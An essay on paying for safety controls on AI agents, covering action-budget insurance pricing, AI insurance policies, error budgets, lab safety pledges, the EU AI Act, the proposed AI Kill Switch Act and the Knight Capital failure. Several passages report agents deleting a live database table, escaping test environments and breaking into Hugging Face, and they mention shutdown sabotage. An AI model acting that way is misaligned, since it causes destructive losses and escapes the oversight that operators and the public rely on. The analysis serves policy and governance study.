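An insurer could in principle charge for an agent's individual actions. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes software that does something similar inside the firm. Before an agent acts, the software makes a cautious estimate of the loss the action could cause and subtracts it from a fixed budget. If too little remains, the agent has to do something safer, such as drafting a refund for a person to approve. Low-risk actions, such as issuing a small coupon, use none of the budget.

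Chen tested this on five simulated customer-service cases: a routine refund, a refund flagged for fraud, a small goodwill coupon, a change of address and a request to delete an account. The losses include wrongful refunds, fraud, compliance penalties and a charge for refusing a valid request. Without that charge, the best agent would be one that refused everything. The table shows how much of the agent's authority each control left in place, with large refunds counting for more than small ones.

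| Control | Authority left to the agent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap | 75% | $287 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
| Budget of 100 or less | 20% | $13 |

The fixed cap took away a quarter of the agent's authority and saved only $15. A budget of 700 left slightly more authority and cut the loss by half, so it matters a great deal which actions a control restricts. The least risky 63 per cent of the agent's authority led to $52 in losses, and the riskiest 37 per cent added $250. Granting that riskiest part makes sense only if it is worth more than $250 per case to the firm, for example in staff time, which the listed losses leave out. If the same pattern held in real use, an insurer could charge nearly six times as much for full authority as for the least risky 63 per cent.

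Chen chose the cases and the size of each loss, so the figures illustrate a pricing method but can't be used to estimate a firm's savings. They also depend on measuring the agent's actions correctly. An early version of the software blocked a $500 refund because it needed 675 units and the budget was 500. But it allowed ten $50 coupons, also worth $500 in total, because each was small enough to use none of the budget. A revised version adds up everything a customer would receive over a period and prices the total before the first payment goes out.

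In a separate test on a live database, the price also depended on the model. When the budget was large enough to let agents delete a table that was still in use, two OpenAI models deleted it in all five runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. Five runs are too few to rank the models, but the difference suggests that an insurer should ask which model a firm uses, and perhaps change the premium when the firm replaces it.

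### The market in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover an AI loss if it met their other terms. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) quotes two researchers who expect this "silent coverage" to end as insurers start to address AI explicitly. Some insurers have added "absolute" exclusions for any claim that involves AI. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports these exclusions in some policies covering company directors, professional errors and the managers of other people's money. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that exclusions from ISO, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, are also spreading.

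Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, from August 2026, found that cyber insurers were largely clarifying how existing cover applies to AI rather than excluding it. QBE, for example, says that its cyber policies still pay if an AI-related event leads to an ordinary cyber incident. In January, however, the specialist insurer Armilla AI (2026) described traditional insurers as retreating from AI risk. That seems true of some kinds of policy, but Armilla sells an alternative to traditional insurers' cover, so it benefits if firms believe this is true of all kinds.

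Armilla launched a separate AI liability policy in April 2025 and now offers up to $25 million of cover per organisation, including for agents that make wrong decisions or misuse their tools. It tests a client's models before covering them, checks the client's risk management against international standards, and provides independent certification with each policy. It also refuses to cover some uses, such as medical diagnosis. A test like this gives a firm good reason to reach the pass mark, but little reason to go further unless the premium also varies with the result.

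Cowbell, an insurer for small and medium-sized firms, will offer a policy for AI agents from 1 January 2027. The policy pays when an agent exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval or fails to operate within established controls (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). It also covers misdirected transactions, which might include the refund agent's payment to the wrong customer. To prove that an agent exceeded its scope, a firm must have defined that scope and recorded what the agent did, so the policy may encourage firms to keep better logs. But it also pays when a control fails, so Cowbell needs some other way to distinguish good controls from bad ones.

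Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, meaning outside the licensing system of the customer's state. Regulators don't approve the prices or wording of such policies, so insurers can experiment with new cover more easily. If the insurer fails, state guarantee funds usually don't cover the customer's claims.

Other companies combine insurance with the control itself. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million, plans to monitor a company's agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor wouldn't have to trust the client's description of its controls, and it would lose money if it blocked too little. Cowbell (2026) offers larger firms a cyber policy that covers some AI incidents, and customers who subscribe to its monitoring service may get an extra benefit. That service is for cyber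 threats in general, so the benefit wouldn't necessarily reward a firm for limiting its own agents. Corgi (2026) lets firms add AI cover to an existing technology policy in separate modules that match how they use AI.

A manager who wants to use insurance to justify a control can ask a broker for two quotes, one with the control and one without. If the premiums are the same, insurance won't help her fund the control.

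The market for these policies is still small. Newsmax cites a Deloitte projection that AI insurance premiums could reach $4.8 billion by 2032. Reuters puts the cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025 and about $28 billion by 2030. Munich Re's head of AI insurance thinks the market for AI cover could eventually become larger than the one for cyber insurance. For the next few years, though, many firms will probably rely on general policies whose premiums depend on many risks besides agents' mistakes.

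### Few claims to learn from

An insurer can learn from many firms at once. In the earlier example, where a control halves a 10 per cent yearly chance of an incident, a single firm could never gather the 430 firm-years needed in each group. An insurer with 860 similar clients, half of them using the control, could gather them in a year. If the control cut the chance from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the insurer would need about 9,400 clients.

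Insurers don't yet have much of a claims record for AI agents. Reuters reports relatively few past claims for losses caused by AI, which makes the risks hard to price. Firms may also replace their models before an insurer has collected enough claims to judge the old ones. Tests with planted attempts at harm can't fully make up for the missing claims data, because they don't show how often real attempts will occur.

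Near misses add little to the claims record. The developers' agents that escaped test environments and attacked other companies caused no reported damage, according to Reuters. If no one has a loss to claim for, neither a court nor an insurer makes the developer pay, however serious the failure of its controls. An insurer could still raise the premium after reading about the escapes, but it would have to estimate the cost of such an event without a reported loss to base the estimate on.

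### One fault, many claims

Insurance works best when clients have losses at different times. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, costing $10 million in total. If the claims are independent, it will see 20 or more in only about one year in 300. If it charges 50 per cent more than the expected claims, it collects $15 million a year in premiums, which easily covers the claims in most years.

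Now suppose all the clients use the same model, and the only danger is a flaw that has a 1 per cent chance of appearing each year and would hit every client. The expected cost is still $10 million a year. But if the flaw appears, the insurer owes $1 billion, or nearly 67 years of premiums. It would have to hold far more capital, buy insurance of its own or exclude this kind of loss. An executive at Verisk, which supplies data and services to insurers, told Reuters that parts of the industry are discussing exclusions for losses that a single AI model or platform causes at many organisations.

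Such an exclusion may keep the insurer solvent, but it also means that premiums no longer reflect the losses individual firms are most likely to neglect. In Pinter's model, each firm already ignores its own contribution to the common loss. If insurers exclude that loss, firms will get no discount for making it less likely.

### Disputes over who pays

Premiums and lawsuits can encourage controls only if it is clear who must bear the loss. Reuters describes a company that gives an agent access to its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes private data. No outsider attacked, and the agent's initial access may have been authorised, so a policy written for break-ins might not pay. Some insurers may also refuse to treat an agent's costly decision as a cyber loss if the agent was working as designed.

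Insurers can settle some of these questions in advance. Chaucer and Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026) describes a package of separate policies for cyber incidents, technology service failures and mistakes by AI systems. When one event involves more than one of these problems, rules agreed beforehand divide the claim according to the harm. This should make it easier to decide which insurer pays, but not whether the developer or the deployer was at fault.

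How accident costs are divided between developers and deployers determines which of them has reason to improve its controls. Tsoy assigns these costs to deployers because a developer doesn't fully control how they train and use its model. But a deployer can't easily correct a flaw in a model it didn't build. To recover its money from the developer, the deployer would have to show that the model caused the loss, rather than the deployer's own prompt, permissions or customer records. A decision log would help to establish the cause, but it could also be evidence that the deployer was at fault, so a firm that fears being sued may prefer to record less.

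The law on fault may hardly matter for small losses. Few customers would sue over a missing $50 refund, and some may not notice it's missing. If an agent made that mistake 10,000 times, the firm could avoid most of the $500,000 cost unless customers acted together or a public authority took up the case.

### Firms that can't pay

Large losses create a different problem, because a firm can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a start-up has $2 million in assets and runs an agent with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $25 million of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $250,000 a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $20,000, so they would turn down a control that removed the danger for $100,000 a year.

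Insurance could correct this, because an insurer covering the full $25 million would charge for the whole risk. At the same markup as before, the premium would be $375,000 a year. The owners would be paying that mainly to protect other people, so they have little reason to buy the policy voluntarily.

A policy also covers harm only up to its limit. If a firm with $25 million of cover causes $100 million of harm, its insurer pays no more than $25 million. A control that reduced the harm to $50 million would save the insurer nothing, so the insurer has no reason to give a discount for it. The firm has little reason to build the control either, unless its own assets could pay for much of the uninsured harm or someone else makes the control a condition of running the agent.

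## Making controls a condition of operating

A firm can stop safety controls from competing with product features by refusing to run an agent without the controls. In Srivastava's scenario, the refund agent saves $2.4 million a year at full volume. Suppose the firm rules that no agent may pay out money until it has a decision log outside its own team's control, and that the log costs $80,000 a year. The product manager then weighs the $80,000 against $2.4 million in savings, rather than against losses that may never happen. Each week without the log costs about $46,000 in lost savings, so she will probably build it quickly.

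Whoever writes the rule now has to decide what the log is worth. If a required control cost $500,000 a year and prevented only $50,000 of losses, the manager would build it just as readily, because the launch would still be worth more than the control cost. A harmless agent that saves $60,000 a year would never launch if its required controls cost $80,000. A good rule therefore bases its requirements on what the agent can do, such as pay out money or delete records. Requiring controls makes the most sense for losses that are very rare or fall on outsiders, because expected-loss figures handle these badly.

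### Error budgets

Many software companies already have a rule that stops new features when a service exceeds its error budget, which is the number of failures it may have over a period. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out a version from Google for a mobile game. The game has to handle 99.9 per cent of requests correctly, so if it receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors. If it exceeds that, the team halts every release except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. A single incident that uses over a fifth of the budget requires a written review and at least one top-priority repair.

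When a release causes errors, the policy makes the team that wanted it give up its next one, so the team has its own reason to prevent errors. Thurgood stresses that the halt gives the team permission to work only on reliability when the figures show this is needed, and isn't a punishment. The team may continue with features if the errors came from a company-wide network fault, or from another team's service when that team has already frozen its own releases. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

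For the refund agent, a firm could set the target from the loss it will tolerate. Srivastava's firm accepts $300,000 a year at $200 per wrong refund, which allows 1,500 wrong refunds out of 600,060, or 0.25 per cent. The target is therefore 99.75 per cent correct. At 1,644 refunds a day, the agent handles 46,032 in four weeks, of which 115 can be wrong. About 460 would be unsafe, and the automated checks from that scenario stop 72 per cent of those. That leaves about 128 wrong refunds, which is over the limit, so the firm would stop expanding the agent until the checks improved.

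The budget gives the team a reason to build in a margin. A control that stopped 75 per cent of the 460 unsafe refunds would only just meet the target. It would let through an average of 115 wrong refunds every four weeks, and chance alone would push the agent over budget in nearly half of all periods. To keep that to about one period in 20, the firm would need an average of about 98, which means stopping 79 per cent.

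An error budget works only for failures that are frequent and visible. The payment system records a refund to the wrong customer as a success, so the firm has to find such refunds by checking a sample or waiting for complaints. Thurgood's policy partly addresses this by requiring reliability work when miscategorized errors would have caused the team to miss its target. Severe failures are harder to deal with, because an agent might delete the production database with one bad request in a million and remain well within budget. For that kind of loss, a firm needs a condition that applies before launch, such as a test showing that the agent can't delete the database.

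Managers also have to enforce the freeze when it delays an important launch. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze on new features the standard response to a run of bad releases, but adds that people can see it as a last resort. A chief technology officer who grants an exception before every important launch is again weighing the controls against new features.

### What the laboratories promised

Labs that train advanced models have made larger promises of this kind. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years, but disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that about six people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to that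 share. A later New Yorker report, relayed by Tech Brew, put the figure at 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Most of the sources said the problem worsened after Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but one said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

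Even with the pledge, the team had to compete for computing power. According to Kahn, its share came from the company's ordinary allocation, which managers reviewed every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. The pledge also left the 20 per cent undefined. One source said the team was never told whether it meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have kept its pledge while giving the team very little until 2026.

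Even a company that kept such a promise could end up devoting a small share of its resources to safety. Twenty per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount, so if the company's total had grown tenfold, that share would have fallen to 2 per cent.

Anthropic's main promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, was to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that a new version removed this pledge in February 2026, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A laboratory is under the most pressure to skip controls when it has no such lead, so the change removed the pledge where it would have mattered most.

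Anthropic now also publishes dated goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which describes them as a "forcing function" to get departments to work together, but also as subject to change. One goal is to have central records of all critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the date for the first phase of its experimental security research from 15 May to 30 September, to free people for more basic security work. It also decided not to set a new goal on data retention, because it thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure. These decisions may be sensible, and Anthropic published them with its reasons, but they show that the dates bind the company only as long as it thinks they are useful.

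OpenAI's latest proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, comes closest to "no control, no operation". Published on 28 September 2026, it argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, in which the model is trained by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because AI models keep developing new and complex behaviour as they improve.

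卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article from the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving and overseeing training runs. The team that wants to train the model writes the safety case. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically. The leader responsible for the run is also accountable for the safety case in performance reviews.

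This design addresses some of the problems that make controls hard to fund. Managers get credit or blame for the quality of the controls in their performance review, before anything goes wrong. The automatic pause penalizes a team that ignores an alert. OpenAI would also store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes, so investigators would have a reliable record.

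The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes them but would also give vetoes to the board and some technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold every veto. He would also count an attempted breach as an incident even when a control stops it. The company would then have many more events to learn from, since blocked attempts should be much more common than successful ones.

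By November, OpenAI had put part of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to release, and acknowledges that the requirements slow releases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's expanded monitoring also adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used by the models it covers. In August, many research workloads were on hold until their teams moved them to more secure environments. A team in that position doesn't have to estimate the value of isolation, because it can't run its workloads without it.

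### Rules a company can rewrite

The weakness of all these rules is that the people who would lose most from a pause can usually change the rule that requires it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has reduced the risks sufficiently. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions, but the whole process stays within the organisation.

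Publicity makes it harder for a company to back out of a commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that good practices spread between companies because job candidates and customers ask for them. He recalls telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice had persuaded them, and says that those companies soon took more interest in it. This may work for practices that outsiders can see, but it works less well when a company quietly drops a promise. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* cites a watchdog, The Midas Project, which found that Anthropic had deleted several commitments from 2023, apparently without notice, so someone had to compare versions of the page to discover the change.

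Competition gives even a company that sincerely wants safety controls a reason to put them off. Suppose a two-month pause to improve controls is worth $50 million to a laboratory but would lose it $100 million of business to rivals that keep operating. The laboratory won't pause alone. If all the laboratories pause, none loses customers and each is $50 million better off. But any of them could then resume early and take $100 million of business from the others, so an agreement to pause needs someone to monitor it and penalise whoever breaks it.

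OpenAI makes much the same argument for common standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI believes these would let companies keep improving their models without putting the more careful companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI had paused training at some cost to itself, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Through it, each could at least learn what the others do.

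A company can act without a binding rule. Nine months after removing its pledge to pause, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Amodei still wants legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that one company backing away from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

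California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, already requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may change the framework, but have to publish the new version and their reasons. The companies have responded by keeping a separate set of voluntary rules, and promises in that set are easier to withdraw. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* separates the compliance framework it uses to meet SB 53 from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) similarly explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further.

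### The EU's rules on logs and oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes two of the controls a legal condition of selling or using "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems for listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure, border control and policing, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts.

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. These logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system works, and the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, where they must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, a log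 might satisfy Article 12 without recording who approved an action, which an investigator would need to know.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A stop button satisfies only part of the article, because a person who can stop the system but approves hundreds of requests a day without reading them isn't exercising much oversight.

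The refund agent would normally fall outside both groups, because refunding customers isn't a listed use, and so would most coding agents. A similar agent that rejected job applicants or decided who could borrow money would be included. The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, but the damage an agent can do also depends on its tools. A coding agent with access to the production database could cause a far larger loss than a careful hiring agent, yet the Act's logging duty would usually apply only to the hiring agent.

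The duties for listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Firms with systems for listed uses got another 16 months, six days before the deadline. A manager who had persuaded her firm to pay for logs in time for the original deadline had spent the money well over a year before the law required it, while a rival that ignored the deadline saved that cost. Her finance director may well suggest waiting to see whether the next legal deadline she cites also moves.

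### Audits and shutdown in the United States

A published framework describes what a developer intends to do, but readers have to trust the developer to follow it. Illinois has addressed this with an audit law, SB 315. Auditors, like investigators, need logs that the developer can't alter.

Congress has mostly concentrated on shutdown. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. An emergency shutdown control rarely saves enough money in everyday use to cover its cost, so firms may never build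 one unless required to.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the Act would require developers to be able to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce a system's computing power, disable single capabilities or shut down the whole model. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after certain incidents, starting with the mildest one that fits the danger. Such incidents could include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The company would carry out the order because the government would have no direct control over the system.

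The bill covers few companies. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned the company offering them at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that had earned $500 million from its system would owe that full amount after 25 days.

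The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. The bill applies to systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses. The attack began in such a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A laboratory could therefore meet the bill's requirements with a shutdown system that covers its products but not its research cluster.

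The bill wouldn't apply to ordinary deployers either. The retailer with the refund agent wouldn't have to build a shutdown control, although an order to the developer could stop its agent without warning. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026) urges businesses to build their own shutdown controls ahead of the bill, and reports that 35 per cent of security leaders can't shut down a rogue agent. The post markets IDC's research service and gives no details of the survey. Its advice may still be good, but the bill as introduced gives businesses little reason to follow it.

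The bill was still in committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the end of the year. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats control both houses in January, though the White House may resist.

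Other federal proposals could weaken state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws offering more protection, but she hasn't published the text. Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also let states go further.

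Amodei's proposals, listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, would make controls a condition of training models as well as releasing them. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and outside testers would check models, which the government could then block. Evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to that of employees. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and would have to meet set safety thresholds before going further. Anthropic supports the waiting rule, but InfoCom reports that it plans to try a wait of only 14 days on its own.

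Critics think these proposals are too lenient. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. In October, safety advocates objected that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A company that helps write the conditions for its own work may know best which are practical, but it also has an interest in making them easy to meet.

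### Knight Capital and the market access rule

US stockbrokers have worked under a rule of this kind since 2011, which by law limits what software can do when it acts faster than people can follow. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule in 2010 because some brokers were letting customers' computers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks. Any broker with direct access to an exchange must now have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a set credit or capital limit, or if its price, size or resemblance to earlier orders makes it look like a mistake. The broker must manage these controls itself and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

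Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. The SEC's 2013 order against it describes what happened on 1 August 2012, more than a year after the rule took effect. Knight was preparing its order router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, and the new code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it. In 2005 it moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

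In late July, a technician copying the new code to the router's eight servers missed one. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9.30.

When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the flag switched on the old function, Power Peg. It kept sending orders to the market because it received no signal that the customers' orders were complete. Staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up having bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion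 of others, and it lost over $460 million. It survived only because outside investors put in $400 million, and it merged with a competitor the next year.

Knight had controls, but in the wrong places. It checked many orders before they reached the router, but not the orders the router sent to the market. One account that received the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Its main tool for monitoring risk depended on a person watching a screen. The SEC found that these arrangements broke the market access rule and that the chief executive's certificate for 2012 was defective. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

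The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the loss, so the risk of such a loss already gave Knight a much stronger financial reason than the fine to get its controls right. Knight still didn't connect one limit to one switch, despite the law and its own interest. A regulator would have found the fault by sending a flood of duplicate orders through a copy of the router, but couldn't have found it by reading the certificate.

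Much of this applies directly to agents. A firm can cap refunds when the agent proposes them and still lose money if a later step repeats the payment, so the last check should come immediately before the money leaves. Rolling back a software change can also make matters worse when staff don't know which version is at fault. The comparison is weaker for setting limits, because an order has a price and a size that a simple rule can check. It is much harder to set a numerical limit that catches an agent's email promising too much or a mistaken change to a database.

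The rule also hasn't prepared the finance industry for agents more generally. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, found that only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy for governing it. In their poll of finance professionals, 88 per cent reported no working framework for agents, although the LinkedIn respondents were self-selected. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that existing rules assume a system behaves the same way between reviews, whereas a firm may retrain an agent every month. Fixed limits on orders would still apply after retraining, but earlier tests of the agent's judgement might no longer be valid.

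### Whether requirements work

One failure can't show whether the market access rule prevented others. Better evidence comes from workplace safety, where California's regulator chose some workplaces to inspect at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, studied these inspections in dangerous industries between 1996 and 2006. They compared 409 workplaces picked at random with 409 similar ones that the state could have picked but didn't. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or a company's chance of survival.

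Random selection deals with the main objection to most studies of controls, which is that careful firms adopt more of them. But inspected and uninspected firms had to obey the same safety laws, so the study measures the effect of inspection, not the law. This matters for the EU's logging duty, which may achieve much less if nobody checks the logs. Workplace inspectors also have decades of experience of what causes injuries, and can often see a hazard such as a missing guard on a machine. Someone inspecting AI agents would have to plant unsafe requests or watch a firm restore a deleted record. Serious agent incidents are probably too rare for the same comparison, but a regulator could inspect deployers at random and then compare near misses at inspected and uninspected firms.

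Evidence from computer security is less favourable to mandates. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, examined security spending and later failures at US healthcare organisations, using a hazard model to estimate how the chance of a failure at any given time varied with an organisation's characteristics. Organisations that invested before a failure had fewer failures afterwards than those that invested in response to one. Early investment helped more when organisations chose it than when outside pressure forced it.

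The organisations weren't assigned at random, so those that invested voluntarily may have had better managers. The result is still plausible, because a hospital that chooses a control presumably picks one that fits its own weaknesses, while one that is required to have a control may buy whatever satisfies the inspector. Similarly, a company required to log its agent's actions might design the log to pass an audit rather than to explain a wrong refund. Healthcare data breaches are a closer comparison for agents' mistakes than injuries are, because breaches and agents' mistakes both involve software and sometimes attackers. But a breach usually exposes records, while an agent can also move money or delete a database.

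Requiring a control can be worthwhile even if firms build a weaker version under the law than they would voluntarily. Suppose 100 firms each have a 10 per cent chance of an incident every year, and 30 of them voluntarily build a control that halves their risk. The expected total is then 8.5 incidents a year. If a law makes the other 70 build a weaker version that cuts their risk by a fifth, the expected total falls to 7.1.

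The law loses most of this benefit if the careful firms do only what it requires. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who fears that a federal standard would create "a sort of false baseline of safety" that companies meet but don't exceed. If the 30 careful firms also switched to the weaker control, the total would be 8 incidents, only slightly fewer than without the law. If the weaker control cut the risk by only a tenth, the total would be 9, more than without the law.

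Thierer gives no evidence that companies would do this, and Kwon and Johnson's study doesn't test it. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by keeping firms liable for harm they cause even when they meet every requirement. Amodei proposes this for frontier developers, according to InfoCom. A firm that had installed only the required controls would then still save money by preventing further losses, at least up to the amount it could afford to pay.

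## Waiting for incidents before building controls

Anyone who requires controls in advance has to guess which ones an agent will need. A firm can avoid much of the guessing by launching with few controls and building one for each failure as it appears. There are good reasons to do this, though it can look like negligence. An agent can fail in more ways than a firm can afford to guard against, and many of those failures will never happen. Incidents show the firm where to spend, whereas a control built on a guess may be useless a year later, once the developer has replaced the model and the new one makes different mistakes.

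Suppose a firm knows of two ways its agent could cause a serious loss, and a control for each would cost $100,000. There is a 50 per cent chance that one of the failures occurs, and the firm has no idea which is likelier. Building both controls now costs $200,000. If the firm waits, it pays nothing unless a failure occurs. It then bears the first loss, L, and builds the one control it turned out to need:

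expected cost of waiting = 0.5 × (L + $100,000)

Waiting is cheaper if L is below $300,000. If L is $100,000, for example, waiting costs $100,000 on average, half the price of building both controls.

Waiting looks better as the number of possible failures grows. If there were ten, and still a 50 per cent chance that one occurs, building every control would cost $1 million, and waiting would be cheaper for any first loss below $1.9 million. Waiting also looks better when controls go out of date. If a new model forced the firm to spend another $50,000 revising each of the two early controls, the threshold would rise from $300,000 to $500,000.

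Knowing more about the risks makes waiting less attractive. If the firm learned that one failure had a 40 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent, it should build the control for the likelier failure if that failure would cause a loss above $150,000, and the control for the other only if the loss would be above $900,000.

### When the defender doesn't know the weakest link

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) explains why a company might rationally leave known weaknesses open. In its model, a defender can block each of several threats at a known cost, but knows only roughly what each attack would cost the attacker, who knows exactly. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest unblocked attack, if it is profitable, and the defender can then block that attack before the next round.

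The paper's numerical example has 25 threats to an asset worth $1 million, and each attack costs the defender $25,000. The table compares a defender who has to choose every defence at the start with one who can add more later.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences built with only one chance | Rounds with an attack | Defences built first if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
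| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
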